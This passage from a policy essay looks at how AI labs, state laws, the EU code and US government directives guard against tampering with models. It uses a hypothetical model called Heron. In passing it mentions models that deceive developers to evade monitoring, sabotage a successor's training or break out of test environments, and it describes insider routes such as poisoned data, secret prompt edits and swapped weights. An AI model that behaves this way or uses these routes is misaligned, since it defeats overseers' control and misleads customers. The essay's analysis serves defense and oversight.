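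Anthropic's own plan starts from its "ASL-3 protections", a set of filters and security controls for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025, according to its list of policy changes, Anthropic narrowed the security standard in that set. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The change extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so the standard would not cover a data engineer working for a foreign intelligence service, even an unsophisticated one. Version 3.4 promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, but that promise alone doesn't extend the standard to those insiders again.

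The plan also includes a goal that would help directly against tampering. Anthropic wants to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behavior by people or models, a state it calls "eyes on everything". The search would also look for training data or processes that conflict with the public constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. Reviewers would then have a published standard to compare the training with, and an executive couldn't easily pass off a secret loyalty as company policy. However, Anthropic describes its plans more fully in a roadmap, and it calls the roadmap's goals "not hard commitments". The logs would also restrain an executive only if that executive couldn't turn them off.

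In October 2024, Anthropic had published security plans that were more specific but also non-binding. It intended to use the SLSA framework for its software builds, require provenance records for packages, let only approved software run on employees' devices, and plant fake model weights to catch intruders. It also planned to require several people to authorize access to the real weights. The stated purpose was to reduce the risk of someone copying them, but the same control could stop a lone tamperer if it also covered changes to the weights.

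Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) made a broader promise, describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to keep this commitment regardless of what its competitors do. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

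That argument applies better to misuse than to tampering. Someone who wants help with a weapon can go to whichever lab has the weakest filters, so one lab's restraint may achieve little. But signed weights and second approvals at Heron's lab protect Heron's customers regardless of what other labs do.

Outsiders can check Anthropic's conduct mainly through its Risk Reports, which explain why the company thinks its models' benefits justify their risks. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic promised only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public review of these reports. For models that automate research, the plan in version 3.4 of the policy is firmer and calls for review by at least one disinterested outside expert. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can elect some of its directors, has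 also had the power to request reviews and approve the reviewers, which makes it harder for management to choose a friendly reviewer. Still, reviewing a report is different from examining a pipeline, and a reviewer who relied on the company's account could miss tampering that the company had missed.

The policy also covers only catastrophic risks. If a bribed engineer trained Heron to favor one company's products, the lab would deceive millions of customers, but the harm would be far from catastrophic.

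OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published their own frameworks, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* quotes a line from each. OpenAI wants its safeguards to withstand misaligned models and malicious actors "either internal or external". Google DeepMind describes protections for important internal uses where a model might undermine human control. Both lines are broad enough to cover tampering, but neither commits the company to a particular check on its weights or data. After somebody edited Grok's prompt, xAI made a more specific promise to publish its prompts, but it appears to have stopped doing so within months.

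### State laws and the European code

California and New York now legally require some of these voluntary practices. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train; the duty to publish a framework applies above $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Companies that sign it |
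| Main duty related to tampering | Publish and follow a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | Substantially the same text as SB 53 | Protect against insider threats, and describe all security measures to the EU's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
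| In force from | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began |

SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. But the clause is about weights, and someone can change a model's behavior without touching the finished weights by poisoning a dataset or editing a system prompt. A lab could satisfy the clause with a framework that addressed neither.

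A more basic limit, according to *Risk Reporting*, is that neither state sets a minimum standard for the plan. Suppose Heron's lab promises that two people will approve every dataset change, and a rival promises "appropriate" controls. Heron's lab could break the law by skipping one approval, while the rival would have little to violate. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to keep the promises vague, and they can leave the most ambitious ones out of the legal document. Anthropic says it addresses SB 53's requirements in separate compliance frameworks, so its scaling policy isn't necessarily the text California would enforce.

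Under SB 53's incident rule, California may also learn of tampering too late. The rule counts unauthorized modification of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If Heron's lab discovered on March 1 that altered weights had contributed to a patient's death, it would have until March 16 to tell the state. If it found the same altered weights before they hurt anyone, this part of the definition wouldn't require a report. Other parts, such as one about models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring, might require one, but they wouldn't cover every near miss. Other labs can learn from near misses which defenses failed while there is still time to fix them.

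The New York deadline and revenue threshold come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), which also reports that a similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could at least test whether a lab follows its own plan, while customers in California mostly depend on an employee or a regulator noticing when a lab doesn't.

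The European code goes further than SB 53 on AI agents. Its signatories agree to protect against insider threats, including "sabotage carried out by models", so they have to consider whether an agent might corrupt its successor's training. They must also tell the AI Office how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. If investigators found that one model was compromised, this information would help them identify which others it had influenced.

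### NSPM-11 and changes to government systems

The US government has a stricter rule for AI that its own national security staff use. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, applies to the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with national security roles. It orders them to ensure that no company or adversary can "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. They must also ensure that outsiders cannot disable or degrade such a system. The memorandum suggests doing this through contract clauses "or other means".

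The rule concerns what a company is able to do, so a promise not to misuse that ability may not be enough. If an agency used Heron through the lab's ordinary online service, the lab could change the system prompt in seconds. To prevent this, the agency would need its own copy on machines it controlled, or a technical control that the lab couldn't override alone. For example, the servers could reject any new weights, prompt or filter that lacked signatures from both the lab and the agency. A chief executive who wanted to make a secret change would then need the agency's approval too.

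Two signatures wouldn't help if the copy already contained a backdoor when the agency accepted it. Anyone who knew the trigger would arguably have the forbidden ability to degrade the system, but the agency might have no way to tell. The memorandum requires testing and verification, which would face the same difficulties as the audits of secretly loyal models. It also doesn't define "materially". If agencies had to approve every small filter adjustment, urgent fixes would be delayed. If they approved only new versions of the weights, a one-line edit to a prompt could take effect without approval.

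As far as the law allows, agencies must cancel contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, predicts that the policies will probably become contract requirements. The public may never see some of the details, because the memorandum calls for a classified annex. The memorandum creates no rights that a company or citizen could enforce in court.

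The memorandum could also help labs with their own security. It gave agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with willing AI companies, which may include joint attack exercises, shared threat intelligence and help vetting staff. Help with vetting would address Thiergart and colleagues' doubts about private background checks. The agencies also had 120 days to develop baseline AI security practices covering integrity as well as confidentiality and availability. However, these practices would apply to national security agencies, and Heron's ordinary customers would still be using a version that the lab could change on its own.

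### The White House accord and its deadlines

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, contains more general, voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent board committee to oversee all this work. A truly independent board committee could provide the check on executives that many of the controls described earlier lack.

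The accord set no dates, but the White House announced some on December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five deadlines:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

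As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The deadline for hiring them also falls a month before the standards are due. The auditors could use that time to suggest improvements, but would then have to audit standards they had helped write.

Nothing in the published descriptions indicates that the standards will address tampering. Mascellino reports that the controls cover a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House's aim of ensuring that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That emphasis is understandable after a year in which several companies' models broke out of their test environments.

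Alignment checks might still catch some tampering, because a model with a secret loyalty could behave badly during them. But they wouldn't detect a replacement of the weights afterward, and an auditor who looked only at alignment could approve a lab that had never signed a model. The companies have until the end of January to write better standards. Requiring signed weights and a check that the served model matches the tested one would be a modest start.

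### A proposal for reporting on internal use

Regulators also need to know what happens to models before release, when employees and AI agents may already be using them to build the next generation. In April 2026, *Risk Reporting* proposed a single format for reports on internal use that would fit the rules in California, New York and the EU. Developers would present evidence about the means, motive and opportunity that models have to misbehave on their own and that insiders have to misuse, steal or maliciously modify them.

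Suppose the lab is concerned that an engineer might poison the training data for Heron's successor. To assess her means, it would test how much more its internal models could help her than public models could. For evidence about her motive, it would use its vetting process and records of security violations. To assess opportunity, it would report how many people have each level of access, how it monitors them, and what would stop a harmful change. The lab would then argue that the remaining risk was acceptable and present the strongest arguments against that conclusion.

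According to the proposal, arguments based on a lack of means are likely to weaken as models improve. Arguments based on opportunity are strongest when people regularly test the controls by trying to defeat them. A list of access rules would therefore be much less convincing than the results of a staged attack in which an employee tried to slip a bad file into Heron's training data.

Developers would update the report every three months. They would also have 14 days to submit a new one if a riskier model or a serious, unforeseen incident undermined their earlier argument. To keep the reporting manageable, a minor change such as a new system prompt wouldn't require a new report by itself. That is reasonable for most edits, but the Grok incidents showed that a few lines can change a model's behavior substantially. A lab could report any prompt edit that bypassed review, however short.

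The proposal also leaves out most attacks by outsiders unless an insider helps them, on the grounds that stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing the weights of a public one. That is not enough reason to leave out tampering by outsiders, because an intruder with an engineer's stolen password could poison Heron's next version just as the engineer could. The report would be more useful if it covered tampering by both intruders and insiders.

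### Public accountability and help for attackers

Under the proposal, the public could read a summary of the evidence about misbehaving models, but the evidence about insiders would go to regulators in a confidential annex. A malicious employee could use a detailed description of access rules, monitoring and staff vetting to plan a way around them. For the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into their systems. *Risk Reporting* also raises the concern that a misbehaving AI model might read the published reports.

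Secrecy is most useful for defenses that fail once an attacker understands them. If Heron's lab published exactly how its data filter worked, an attacker could write poisoned text that passed it. If the lab revealed which of its stored weights were fakes planted as traps, the traps would be useless, although Anthropic could safely announce that it planned to set them. Publicity weakens a signature check very little, because knowing that Heron's servers reject unsigned weights doesn't help anyone forge a signature.

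Confidentiality also has limited value against insiders. An engineer who helped build the monitoring system already knows how it works, so keeping the annex confidential may hide more from customers than from her. The problem is worse with a corrupt executive, who might approve the annex before the regulator sees it and could describe a two-person rule without mentioning who can waive it. The regulator would need some evidence that didn't pass through management, such as logs sent directly to an auditor or interviews with the staff who run the controls.

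Heron's lab could publish some figures without revealing much, such as how many releases went ahead without a second approver, how often staff used an emergency override, and whether outside experts had managed to alter a model in a staged attack. A bad result might attract attackers, so the lab could delay publishing it until it had fixed the problem, up to a set deadline. Without a deadline, the lab could keep an embarrassing failure secret indefinitely by leaving the repair unfinished.

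Banerjee and Aarne want the Department of Homeland Security to establish a center where frontier developers and national security agencies exchange information about threats. Heron's lab could use the center to warn other developers about a poisoned dataset before it was ready to tell the public. Banerjee and Aarne also propose voluntary NIST frameworks with concrete technical guidance on protecting AI systems throughout development. Auditors could check companies against this guidance, which would be more specific than each company's own promises.

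Confidential reports are more useful if the people who receive them can act on them. A state official might read in Heron's annex that a single administrator can replace the weights and erase the record. If the lab had never promised otherwise and the law set no minimum standard, the official might have no clear way to make the lab change this, and customers wouldn't know enough to demand a change.
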